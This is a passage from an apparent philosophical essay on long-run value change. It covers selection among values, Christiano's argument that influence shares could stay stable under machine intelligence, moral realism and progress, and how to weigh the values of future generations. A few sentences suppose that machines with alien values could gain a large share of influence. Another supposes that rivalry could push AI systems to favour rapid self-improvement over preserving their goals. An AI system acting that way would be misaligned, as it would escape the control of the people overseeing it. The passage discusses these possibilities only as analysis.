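| One in a million | 13,822 generations (346,000 years) | 18,420 generations (460,000 years) |

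The minority's share of the population would barely change over recorded history, but over a billion years even a one-in-a-million minority would dominate for more than 99.9% of the time. If digital minds produced a new generation every day, with the same advantage per generation, that minority would grow to half the population in about 38 years.

The table assumes that B keeps its advantage throughout, which is a strong assumption when technology is changing. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a practice can be advantageous at one level of technology and fail at the next, so rapid progress leaves selection too little time to finish. If progress slows or stops, whichever practice is advantageous at that level can spread without interruption. So technological maturity, which MacAskill expects to help regimes last, would also give selection as much time as it needs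 wherever several regimes remain.

Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land could feed more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Most people would probably not have chosen this, and no one was in a position to choose. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

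He gives two speculative versions. In the first, digital minds that compete for work might be edited, or might edit themselves, until they keep only the traits that make them productive. In an extreme case he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete. A galaxy full of such workers would be worth nothing by the standard of founders who wanted flourishing minds. In the second, settlers spread through space, and those who spend resources on anything except further settlement gradually lose out to those who don't.

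Selection does not have to end that badly. Assadi notes that the present world is largely a product of evolution and contains many good things. But the values that win seem unlikely to match perfectly the values a founder would rank highest, and founders with a fussy view need a near-perfect match.

### When selection is weak

Hanson now complains that there is too little selection, which may look like a reversal. He uses *cultural drift* to mean change in a culture's shared features that no longer responds to whether they help it survive. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of one of his talks, Hanson holds that selection between species does more to produce adaptive traits than selection within a species, and that the same is true of cultures. He argues that there are now far fewer cultures, and that famine and war kill off fewer of them, so most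 change happens within cultures and nothing weeds out the bad changes.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single global elite culture. Meanwhile, the economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for large cultural changes that have little to do with survival. He sees falling birth rates as a sign that the dominant culture is becoming less adaptive.

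This fits his earlier list, in which culture drift and competition were separate causes. The steering objective changes whether strong competition pushes culture in a particular direction or weak competition lets it drift. Founders might even prefer drift, since a culture that doesn't have to compete can keep things that are good but don't help it survive.

But if Hanson is right about birth rates, this stable period may be short. Suppose women in a group that makes up 1% of the population have three children each, other women average 1.5, and all the children keep their parents' values. The group's size relative to the rest doubles each generation, and it becomes the majority within seven generations. The assumption that children keep their parents' values matters most, because large families don't enlarge a group if its young people leave as fast as they are born.

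### Whether this century is special

Tomasik gives a more general reason to doubt that present values will last. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years in an enormous variety of forms, so he argues that it would be very surprising if the values of 21st-century humans were the ones that survived for billions of years more. He calls this a Copernican principle, after the astronomer who removed the Earth from the centre of the universe. To show how a temporary trend can mislead, he imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices its ancestors' tails getting longer and predicts ever longer tails. People who expect the recent growth of compassion to continue forever might be making the same mistake.

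No creature before the computer age could store a goal as digital data and copy it exactly. This is an obvious reason to reject the argument's assumption that all forms of life have similar chances of making their goals permanent. If some generation's goals do become permanent, it will almost certainly be a generation with that ability, so the first agents to have it would be in a special position. Fish and early mammals never had a chance of making their goals permanent, so their failure is weak evidence about agents who do have a chance.

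That reply does not show that the people alive today are those agents. Copying a file is much easier than copying everything a person cares about, and the first agents able to copy all of that may live long after this century. Tomasik thinks that goals might become fixed after drifting so far that present-day humans would find them almost completely alien. He also states his principle in a second form, which does not depend on comparing species: people who believe they are special are usually wrong, just as someone who believes he is the smartest person alive almost certainly isn't.

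The first group able to copy its goal exactly could protect it from internal drift, but would still have to keep its power against everyone who learned to copy goals later. The Copernican argument is therefore a fair reason to start with a low probability that present values will last, but it gives little support to the conclusion that no values ever will.

### Christiano's argument that influence will hold steady

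Copying values perfectly might be enough to keep the objective constant if each set of values could also keep its share of power. Christiano argues that machine intelligence could let them do so. He begins with a model he calls naive and contrary to the facts, in which whoever controls resources today uses them to produce tomorrow's resources and controls those too. If everyone reinvested everything, the holders of a set of values who controlled 1% of the world's resources would expect to keep 1% indefinitely.

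He gives four reasons why nothing like this happens now, all of which come from the importance of people, whom no one can fully own or control. Machines could reverse each of them:

| Why shares decay today | What machine intelligence could change |
|---|---|
| Children do not reliably share their parents' values | Owners could directly set the values of new machines |
| An owner of 1% of capital receives only about 0.3% of world output, because most of the rest goes to wages | Machines would do the work, so their owners would receive the income from labour too |
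| Governments would tax or confiscate a very large fortune | Machines might gain political representation, so a value held by 1% of them would have 1% of the votes |
| Owners die and must rely on managers with somewhat different aims | A machine manager could share its owner's aims exactly and never retire |

Christiano considers the conclusion plausible but "very far from certain". He also warns that machines with alien values might gain a large share of influence as a result of the transition.

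His model already contains some selection, so it does not predict that the current mixture of values will survive. Values that favour spending now lose influence to patient ones, and the shares of influence settle only once patient values hold nearly all of it. Suppose capital returns 5% a year and two groups start equally rich. If one reinvests all its returns and the other spends a tenth of them, the patient group will own 99% of their combined wealth after about 960 years.

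Tomasik objects first that some investments do better than others. Some people buy into Google and others into Pets.com, a famous dot-com failure. Christiano had conceded in a comment that his argument implies only that a share stays constant in expectation, and the actual share can still change greatly. Suppose two value systems each start with half the world's wealth, neither has any lasting advantage, and luck shifts the logarithm of the ratio between their wealth by a typical 0.1 a year. The chance that one of them holds more than 95% of the wealth is about 35% after 1,000 years and about 77% after 10,000 years, even though the expected share of each is still exactly half.

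Whether these fluctuations matter depends on what is being forecast. If value is proportional to the share of resources that the founders' heirs control, a constant expected share is enough to calculate the expected total, because the fluctuations cancel out. It is much less useful for predicting what the world will actually be like.

Tomasik's other objections are more damaging because they concern changes that do not average out. Christiano's model needs property rights to last, but almost every political institution that once looked secure has collapsed, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. AI development could continue despite such upheaval, so the question would still matter. The Soviet Union, for example, became a superpower after a revolution. In reply to a related point, Christiano argued that if a disaster wiped out half of all capital owners at random, each owner's expected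 share would not change. Tomasik answers that the losses from wars are not random. People with similar values live near each other, and Germany suffered such losses in the Second World War partly because of its regime's values.

Coalitions can also shift power systematically. States often unite against a country that threatens to dominate them, which makes a large share of power more likely to shrink, although they sometimes join the strongest side instead. Christiano agrees that a coordinated effort to eliminate a particular value would undermine his model, with or without machines.

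Tomasik nevertheless allows that if the competing values stay fixed, a value's expected future power may be roughly proportional to its present power. He worries more that the values might change. If nearly all of today's values have vanished in a thousand years, their present shares of wealth will be a poor guide to which values hold power then.

### Whether competition will keep acting on values

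The disagreement is about whether competition will keep changing which values powerful agents hold, or whether values and competitive success will become independent. One reason to expect continued competition is that some values help their holders win. For example, agents who love hard work might outcompete agents who love leisure.

An agent that values leisure could avoid this if it were far-sighted enough. It could work as hard as its rivals until it was safe from them, and enjoy its leisure afterwards. If every agent did the same, they would all compete in the same way whatever they ultimately wanted, so competition would not favor some goals over others.

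But the plan works only if the agent that reaches safety still wants leisure. The original agent must ensure that its later versions and successors keep its goal, which may take substantial resources. An agent that would accept any successor having power does not need to check. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI that makes a billion changes to itself without proving them correct is effectively guaranteed to go wrong. If the risks were independent, even a 50% chance of avoiding any error would require a failure rate below one in 1.4 billion per change. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are feasible for messy learning systems, and notes that rivalry may push AI systems to put rapid improvement ahead of preserving their goals. If checking slowed an agent's growth by only 0.1% per generation, the agent would be in the position of value system A.

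An agent that is careless about protecting its goals may have heirs that want many different things, so its carelessness does little to spread its own values. Competition would probably favour agents that protect their goals to some extent but not as much as possible. How much protection it favours would depend on how quickly agents gain from expanding into unclaimed resources. Values would then keep changing, though perhaps more slowly than they have among humans.

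Three conditions could stop competition from deciding the future, according to Assadi: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence. A forecaster who thinks an evolutionary future inevitable without any of them can set a lower limit on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

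The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier conditions have failed. If each probability is 50%, the lower limit is 12.5%. To get below 1% with three equal probabilities, the forecaster must believe that each condition has at least a 78% chance of being met even if the earlier ones are not. The lower limit shrinks in proportion to the chance that humanity goes extinct, or AI seizes power, before competition has changed the balance of values. It would also no longer hold if agents could protect their goals without giving anything up, because competition might then not change that balance.

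Some of this can be observed. The case for independence would be stronger if developers learned to pass goals on to more capable AI systems cheaply and reliably, and if those who took the trouble did not fall behind those who skipped it. Christiano's model would gain support if wages became a small part of world income and large fortunes stayed large and were still used for the same purposes generations later. Evidence for continued competition would include careless developers outcompeting careful ones, or foundations and companies drifting from their founders' purposes even with AI managers.

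Societies have resisted competitive pressure for decades, but it is unclear whether they can do so indefinitely. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day, with no outside authority to enforce the rule. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Many governments restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and Assadi thinks looser rules would make their countries more competitive. Assadi suspects that such restraint is possible because incomes are now far above subsistence, which may not last if growth ends and populations catch up.

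Observation is much better at revealing strong selection than at ruling out weak selection. If A and B start with equal shares and B grows 0.1% faster per generation, B's share will be 50.1% after a century. No survey of values could detect that change, but if B kept the same growth advantage for a million years, A's share would fall to about four parts in a billion billion.

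## The view that change is moral progress

When a value spreads because its holders have more successors, its spread is not evidence that it is good. Some philosophers think that much of the change in recent centuries happened instead because people came to see that slavery, torture and wars of conquest were wrong. If these philosophers are right and the process continues, a forecaster should expect alignment to rise over time. Founders who prevented every change to their objective would then also preserve their own mistakes.

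### A standard that stays put

A society might care most about honour, then equality, then piety, and then honour again. Each generation would judge by its own values, so each would think it had improved on its parents. After three supposed improvements, the society would have the values it started with.

Moral realism offers a fixed standard for judging changes in values. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) defines realism as the view that some truths about what is good or right hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. On this view, slavery was wrong in ancient Greece even though Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, and it would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it.

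Idealising views judge people's values against those they would hold after idealised reflection. Philosophers often describe the end point of this reflection as *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together and fit the facts. People can still be wrong on these views. Street's example is a man who thinks that someone's membership of an out-group is a reason to treat them worse. He is mistaken if he would drop this judgement in reflective equilibrium, even if there are no moral facts apart from what people value.

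An idealised standard stays constant only if someone specifies whose reflection counts. If the founders' reflection counts, the standard stays the same even when their heirs' values change. If each generation uses its own reflection, the standard changes from one generation to the next unless they would all eventually reach the same conclusions.

### Why neither standard favours freezing values

A realist should expect to be wrong about some moral facts, since past societies were wrong about many other things. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) compares early moral beliefs to the medieval theory that diseases come from an imbalance of four bodily humours. A government that had permanently protected that theory would have prevented modern medicine. Huemer allows that only a small minority of moral beliefs may amount to knowledge, so many may need correcting.

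The idealising view leads to the same advice. If a society's present values differ from those it would hold after reflection, locking in the present ones means it will always fall short of its own standard. But neither view implies that every change is an improvement. Propaganda or competition could push values away from the standard, so both views give people a reason to protect their ability to find and correct mistakes.

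Ord and MacAskill have suggested that humanity should pursue moral progress deliberately. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to a low level and then begin a *long reflection* to work out what kind of future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill treats the long reflection as an ideal to approximate and does not expect it to happen in full.

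The delay would use up little of the future on the timescales longtermists consider. Ten thousand years is a hundred-thousandth of a billion years, so a reflection of that length would be worthwhile if it improved the rest of the future by slightly more than 0.001%. This assumes that waiting adds no danger, and Hanson's warning about lock-in is a reason to doubt that.

### The liberal trend as evidence

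Huemer thinks history provides evidence that moral facts exist and that people are discovering them. His evidence is a shift towards liberalism, which he defines broadly as recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. He finds this shift on nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. Europe had about 35 murders a year per 100,000 people in 1300 and has about 3 today. In 1804 the sitting vice president of the United States killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over some disparaging remarks. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when Huemer wrote.

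Huemer argues that the rival explanations fail. Genes change too slowly. No gene for racism disappeared from the American population in the 1960s, when the segregation laws ended, and there is no reason to think racists started having fewer children. Culture can change fast enough, but saying that children now learn that slavery is wrong doesn't explain why their culture began to teach it. If slavery declined because industry made it unprofitable, other causes must have made torture, conquest and male-only voting less attractive at around the same time. Huemer finds this too much of a coincidence, because the changes fit one coherent outlook, kept the same direction for centuries and reached nearly every society. He thinks it simpler to suppose that liberalism is correct and that people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate.

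If the nine issues were independent coin tosses, the chance of all nine landing on the liberal side would be one in 512. But if a single cause affected every issue, the whole pattern would be about as surprising as one toss. Huemer's argument is therefore strong against nine separate explanations but much weaker against a shared one. Hopster (2019) replies in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the historical data better fit antirealism, the view that there are no mind-independent moral truths, and that antirealists have more ways to explain the trend than they have used.

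### How moral views could improve

Safety might be the shared cause. In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell (2016) argue that humans evolved a flexible response, so people who detect signs of threat from outsiders while growing up tend to develop an exclusive morality rather than an inclusive one, which extends concern beyond their own group. Their later book, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, calls inclusive morality a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which the species evolved. It can erode if those conditions return.

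Huemer considers a similar idea, a gene that makes people liberal when they are secure and well off. He objects that it is unclear why evolution would have favoured such a gene, and that rich, secure aristocrats were usually not at all liberal. Buchanan and Powell's theory answers the first objection, because suspicion of outsiders is useful when outsiders are dangerous. It may also answer the second, since threat, not poverty, triggers this suspicion, and many aristocrats grew up expecting war. If the theory is right, one cause could explain much of the liberal trend without any moral facts. Moral facts could still exist, and safety might make them easier to see.

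Safety alone does not determine what people will conclude about outsiders. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer describes how argument could also influence their conclusions. People who have to justify their conduct to their group cannot just say that their interests matter more because those interests are theirs. Once they accept this, they need a reason to favor their group over outsiders, and may not find a good one. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't tell beforehand how far it will take them.

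Most people do not follow such arguments very far, but Huemer explains how a society might still improve in steps, without anyone seeing the whole truth at once. At any time, a few people see slightly past their society's errors. They tend to argue better than their opponents, because noticing the errors takes some independence of mind, and they are more likely than average to be writers, professors or leaders. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but would not tolerate atheists. Once people had accepted as much toleration as Locke wanted, later reformers could argue for more.

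Victims of a wrong can also campaign against it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) attributes much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty to wronged groups that persuaded others, protested, went on strike and built movements. These groups had a strong motive to notice the wrong and could describe it to people who had never experienced it.

### Whether the trend will continue

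Forethought agrees that prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved, but considers this only weak evidence that future views will be right. One reason is that people judge the past by the values they were brought up with, so they would probably have seen a trend towards the truth whatever values history had led to.

Huemer answers by comparing moral reform to science. Most people believe that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because experts told them, although trusting experts would have misled people in most societies. He argues that they still know the Earth's age because modern science is a reliable process, and he thinks moral reform is one too. But reformers cannot test their methods against predictions, as scientists can. They can show only that their views are more consistent or have become more widely shared. Huemer has a better argument that does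 not assume liberalism is correct. We would expect both evolution and culture to make people favour their own group, and liberal values oppose that bias. This is some evidence that people have overcome one source of error, though others may remain.

People may also overestimate how much has improved. Forethought points out that families have become much smaller, which is a loss on the total utilitarian view that the sum of well-being should be as large as possible. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would now have more than a billion people, most of whom would presumably have good lives in a rich democracy. Imprisonment has increased hugely. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Each example is open to dispute, but together they weaken Huemer's claim that it is hard to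 think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

The trend may also depend on conditions that will not last. Industrial societies may favour liberal and egalitarian values because societies with those values do better economically. Forethought points out that this advantage could disappear once human labour no longer has economic value, which it expects to happen after AGI arrives. The trend could also have been an accident of who industrialised first and who won the great wars, or growing trade may have rewarded conformity. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that its members should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their beliefs changed to match the law, and might have changed just as sincerely if the law had been worse.

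Buchanan and Powell also caution that moral progress towards inclusion is "not inevitable or perhaps even probable". Their theory predicts regress if people start to feel threatened again, even where earlier generations accepted the arguments for inclusion.

Self-advocacy may not correct every moral wrong, even if it keeps working in other cases. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot campaign against it. Forethought expects that people will be able to design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. That servitude might still be wrong, but self-advocacy would not reveal this, because the minds would sincerely say that they were happy. People who never come into existence cannot complain either, so their silence does not settle whether it is good to create more happy lives. On such questions, progress would have to come from argument, without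 the pressure from self-advocacy that helped earlier reformers.

### Evolution and the starting point

Street's objection is harder to answer, because it applies to moral argument itself. Natural selection strongly influenced what humans value. A creature that saw danger to its offspring as a reason to attack them would leave few descendants, and people in every culture tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Street asks the realist how this influence relates to the moral facts.

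If evolution shaped people's values with no relation to moral facts, those values are unlikely to match the facts, just as a boat pushed by wind and tides is unlikely to reach Bermuda. The other possibility is that ancestors who could perceive moral facts had more surviving children. Street thinks this is bad science because there is a simpler explanation. A tendency to protect children spreads because the protected children survive, whether or not parents ought to protect them.

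People can test a moral judgement only against their other moral judgements and the ordinary facts, so reflection may not correct for evolution's influence in the way a realist might hope. If evolution distorted all their moral judgements, reflection uses some distorted judgements to examine others. That would undermine both Singer's arguments and the judgements of Huemer's reformers. Street adds that any good scientific explanation of people's values raises the same problem. If Buchanan and Powell are right, for instance, a realist must explain why a safe childhood should bring people closer to the moral facts.

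Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral facts are all flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers what follows if a normative claim is true and what follows if it is false. The claim that pain is bad could illustrate this. If it is true, evolution led people to a true belief, though only because avoiding pain helped them survive. If it is false, people are wrong about pain, and a realist can admit that. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had about moral knowledge. Huemer compares ethics to mathematics, where people know facts that do not cause their beliefs or anything else.

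These replies may save realism, but they help a forecaster less, because moral facts might exist even if future people are unlikely to find them. Skarsaune's argument does not show which of the two cases people are in. Moral philosophers also have no way to settle disputes as decisively as mathematicians can with proofs that nearly all of them accept.

An idealiser can accept everything Street says about evolution. Natural selection gave people their starting values, and the standard is whatever survives when they examine those values in light of one another, so it is no coincidence that people mostly value what evolution led them to value. But the standard then depends on where the reflection starts. Street imagines humans who evolved more like lions, among whom females did not hold it against a male when he killed their offspring. Such people might reflect without error and still see little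 wrong in the killing. Likewise, heirs with redesigned minds could reach perfect reflective equilibrium and endorse something the founders would reject after equally careful thought.

### Where reflection leads

There are reasons to hope that people who start with similar values will agree in the end. Forethought notes that many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence would settle their disagreement. People with very different worldviews also agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good.

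But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them while ultimately wanting different things. As technology lets people pursue their exact aims, this agreement may break down. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might come to resemble constant, uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left. Someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying preferences would think such a life was getting worse as it approached that state.

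People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought observes that two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but that this gives little reason to think they will be close after a hundred miles. If two people's views started at the same point and each followed a random walk, they would typically be about 14 steps apart after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000.

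This changes if reflection tends even slightly towards the same answer. Suppose that before each random step, both people close 1% of their distance to a common point. They will typically stay only about ten steps apart, however long they walk. The two sides therefore disagree about whether such a pull exists. Huemer's reformers would provide one, since he requires only that some people see a little more accurately than their neighbours. On an idealising view, each person may be drawn to a different point, and more reflection would only make the remaining differences clearer.

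Forethought thinks there would be many such points, because reflection leaves many choices open. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would need to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People also have to choose how to reflect, for instance how to weigh a simple theory against an intuition that conflicts with it.

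The order in which people learn things could matter too. A woman might be torn between loyalty to her family and equal concern for strangers. She may come to regard loyalty as a bias if she studies the case for impartiality first, or to regard impartiality as cold if she first spends years caring for a sick parent. Both versions of her could eventually read the same books, and each could approve of the route she took. Without a moral fact to appeal to, she has no neutral way to decide which version is mistaken. Forethought, citing the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also suspects that many people would see their idealised self as an undesirably alien creature.

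An idealiser can reply that a standard does not have to be exact to be useful. If nearly every reasonable way of reflecting would lead people to condemn slavery, then abolishing it was progress by the standard each of them supports, even if they disagree about other things. This is a good defence of many past reforms, but it is less helpful to founders with a fussy view, because the details on which reasonable ways of reflecting disagree could account for most of the value those founders hope for.

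### Whether people would act on the answer

Even if reflection led to the right answer, people would still have to care about it. Forethought distinguishes between wanting a particular thing one believes is good, such as helping the poor, and wanting to do whatever is good. Only people of the second kind would change course on learning that something else was better. Most people today seem closer to the first kind, since they rarely act as though they were deeply ignorant about morality and anxious to find out more.

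Moral facts, if they exist, could make the problem worse, because they might be very different from anything people now want. On one theory, believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it, so people might prefer not to find out, like someone who refuses to listen to a lecture about giving to charity. On the rival theory, a person can believe an act is wrong and not care, like someone who agrees with the lecture but gives nothing. If there are no moral facts, each person's standard is closer to what that person already wants, so motivation is less of a problem, but people are less likely to agree on one standard.

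AI advisers far more intelligent than humans could improve the reasoning without changing this. Forethought gives the example of someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests above anyone else's. They would probably buy the present anyway.

Wealth might lead people to do more good, because they tend to run out of things to buy for themselves before they run out of ways to help others. Even a very rich person with only a weak wish to do good could eventually devote most of their spending to it. The evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. Some selfish wishes may also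 have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival. Forethought thinks a near-best future is more likely to come from trade between people with different values than from everyone converging on the right ones.

### What a forecast of rising value requires

Someone who predicts that values will keep improving needs four things to be true. There must be a true or privileged standard, some process must bring values closer to it, people must be moved by what they find, and there must be enough time before the steering objective is locked in. A different part of the forecast fails if any one of them is missing:

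| What is missing | What could still happen | What no longer follows |
|---|---|---|
| A true or privileged standard | Values keep moving in the same direction | Later values are better |
| A process that tracks the standard | People reflect and argue for as long as they like | They get closer to the right answer |
| Motivation | People learn what would be best | They try to bring it about |
| Time before lock-in | Values improve for a while | The improved values steer the long-run future |

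If each condition has a 70% chance of holding given that the ones before it do, the chance that all four hold is 24%. At 90% each, it is 66%.

The last condition matters even to an optimist, because the process Huemer describes is slow. Suppose each generation of 25 years closes 5% of the gap between its values and the right ones. Society would need about 340 years to close half the gap and more than 1,100 to close 90% of it. A lock-in a century from now would leave 81% of the gap in place permanently. AI might speed up moral reasoning, but it could also make lock-in happen sooner, so a forecaster needs to know which effect would be larger.

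Forethought's objections mainly concern whether most people will converge on the right values and act on them. A forecast of rising value requires only that future people do somewhat better than present ones. By many standards, abolishing factory farming and changing nothing else would be enough. But on a fussy view, alignment could rise from 1% to 5% and the future would still lose nearly all of its achievable value. MacAskill's own estimates have moved within a similar range. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after considering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then revised it to between 5% and 10% after studying them more closely.

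## Whose values should rank the future?

The founders in the wilderness example rank their heirs' empty planets as a loss, while the heirs rank them as a success. A moral realist can say that both should use the true ranking, if it can be found. Everyone else has to choose a ranking objective before adding up a total, and decide whether people who live later get any say in that choice.

### One ranking for every age

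Nesov (2010), in *Value Deathism*, argues for judging the whole future by present values. If later agents want other things, he writes, nobody will be optimising the future for what we care about, so it will be far worse than it could have been. The core of this is nearly a matter of logic. Let x be the best achievable future by a ranking U, and y the best by another ranking U₂. Then

U(x) ≥ U(y)

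because no achievable future beats x by U. Descendants who aim at y and fully succeed still cannot do better, by U, than descendants who aim at x and succeed.

The inequality does not show how big the loss is. Nesov thinks it is enormous, but x and y could be nearly equally good, and only a fussy view guarantees that they are not. The heirs' ranking also gives the reverse inequality, U₂(y) ≥ U₂(x), so they can call the founders' favourite future a loss with just as much justice. Anyone with a ranking must therefore admit that a change of aims may bring a loss by that ranking, but this does not explain why a projection should use today's ranking rather than a later one.

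Nesov was answering Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel had written that human values have always changed, already take many forms, and will probably keep changing along with technology. Hanson agreed, and called it "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors'. Nesov compares this acceptance of drift to what he calls deathism. People who are sure they cannot avoid death often persuade themselves that death is good, and he thinks people who expect values to drift persuade themselves that drift is good. Gradual drift feels normal, but it can end as far from present values as a sudden change would.

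Readers of *Value Deathism* objected in the comments. One joked that it would be great to be the undisputed ruler of the universe, but that he doesn't try because he would probably fail and trying would do harm. That is a fair point about what to do, but a person can give up on preventing something and still count it as a loss. Another reader went further, arguing that someone who longs to square the circle should stop wanting to once they learn that it is impossible. That would change the ranking itself. But alignment already compares the future only with the best that anyone could achieve, so impossible hopes do not lower it. If Finnveden and colleagues are right that a civilisation could keep a fixed objective for a very long time, then a constant objective is not an impossible hope.

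When Hanson says "not ideal", he concedes that he would rank a future with his own values higher, but he doesn't think the difference is a disaster. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes a passage that gives one reason, in which he compares living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals obey laws that protect their property. This is sensible advice for people who will be alive at the handover. Under such laws, the founders would keep their homes and pensions while their heirs emptied every other world. Founders who cared only about their own retirement could accept that, but these founders wanted space full of flourishing minds.

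The ranking also depends on what "our values" means. A commenter distinguished the values of modern, educated Westerners from a core that every civilisation so far has shared, such as the view that it would be a shame if humanity were wiped out. Hanson's comparison with our ancestors mostly concerns changes in the first set of values. Someone who ranked futures only by the shared core might see little drift in recent history, and would have less to fear from similar changes in the future.

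### How a fixed ranking can approve of change

Founders can keep one ranking of possible futures without wanting their heirs' values to stay the same. One of Nesov's critics wrote that he values decisions by people who have seen what the future is like and thought about it. Another pointed out that his ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest, but would probably change their minds if they saw how well loans work in a modern economy. If founders want their heirs to learn and reflect like this, they will rank a society that changes its mind above a society with fixed views.

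A toy example shows that this is consistent. Let x be 1 if a world has cities and −1 if it is wilderness. Let c be 1 if the people living then want cities and −1 if they want wilderness. Suppose the founders rank each century by

U = c × x

The function stays the same for a billion years, but it scores cities higher while people want cities and wilderness higher once they want wilderness. Alignment can therefore stay at 1 as their preferences change, even though the same function is used for the whole sum.

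Most people approve of changes in values only within limits. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything, but wishes he valued it slightly less and frivolity slightly more. His friend Gail gets the balance about right, and he expects to become more like her if they spend more time together. By his present standard that would be an improvement, but coming to care about nothing but jokes would be a change for the worse. Founders might likewise approve of heirs who became kinder or changed their minds after hearing good arguments, and disapprove of heirs whose values came from propaganda.

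This leaves less for Nesov and Hanson to disagree about. If the founders really want whatever their heirs would choose after honest reflection, they lose nothing when the heirs turn to wilderness, provided honest reflection caused the turn, unless they also care what the heirs choose. Most people probably care about both the reflection and the choice. Few would be content with a future full of torture just because its inhabitants had arrived at it by careful argument.

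### Why other ages might count

The reason to count later values in their own right is clearest in a single life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considers someone who for years wanted above all to be a poet, and whose desire did not depend on his still wanting it later. Now he has lost interest. Most people would say that his old wish gives him no reason to write poems. Most people also think that a young worker should save for retirement and consider what they will want then. If desires count whenever they occur in a life, the would-be poet's past desire should count too. Counting only present desires would exclude it, but would also allow the worker to ignore what they will want in retirement.

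Parfit's other well-known case is a young Russian who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He worries that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. If he asks years later, she has to decide whether to keep her promise to the younger man or grant the older man's request. A society that locks in its objective puts all its heirs in the older man's position.

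Pettigrew discusses a milder version. Fernando can irrevocably commit now to giving 10% of his pension to effective charities. He would like to, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Under standard decision theory, people should act on their beliefs and values, but the theory doesn't specify which year's values Fernando should use.

Pettigrew's answer is to combine the person's present beliefs with a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. In symbols, the value of an act a is

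V(a) = Σₛ p(s) Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(a, s)

where p(s) is the probability the person now gives to the world being in state s, uᵢ is the utility function of self i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose that Fernando today gives the charities 10 and his children 4, and that when he retires he will give the charities 3 and his children 8. With equal weights the charities win by 6.5 to 6, so he should sign. If he gives his older self a weight of 60%, the children win by 6.4 to 5.8. The result changes when the older self's weight passes about 55%.

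### From one life to many generations

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes treating himself as "a corporate entity", a collection of selves with different values. He applies a method for groups to one person, so extending it to a series of generations is a natural next step. The argument against favouring the present carries over well, because every generation is the present one while it lives.

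The argument also applies to the past. Founders who want their heirs to respect their values should ask how much they respect their own ancestors' values. Many people in the past wanted their descendants to keep the family religion even if those descendants stopped believing in it. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points out that ideals typically work this way. Someone who wants to be honest in old age wants this even if they become dishonest and stop caring by then. If such wishes still count after people have dropped them, the decline of a religion was partly a loss, even if everyone alive is glad of it. Pettigrew also discusses whether people who benefit from an earlier self's sacrifices owe something to that self's values, and citizens could ask the same about those who died defending their nation.

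Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Fernando at 70 shares a body and many memories with Fernando at 30, and he gets to spend what he saved when he was younger. Founders who gave up their cities to please heirs who preferred wilderness would get nothing back. A generation's choices also determine who will be born later, and how many, so whose values go into the average depends on the choice the average is supposed to guide.

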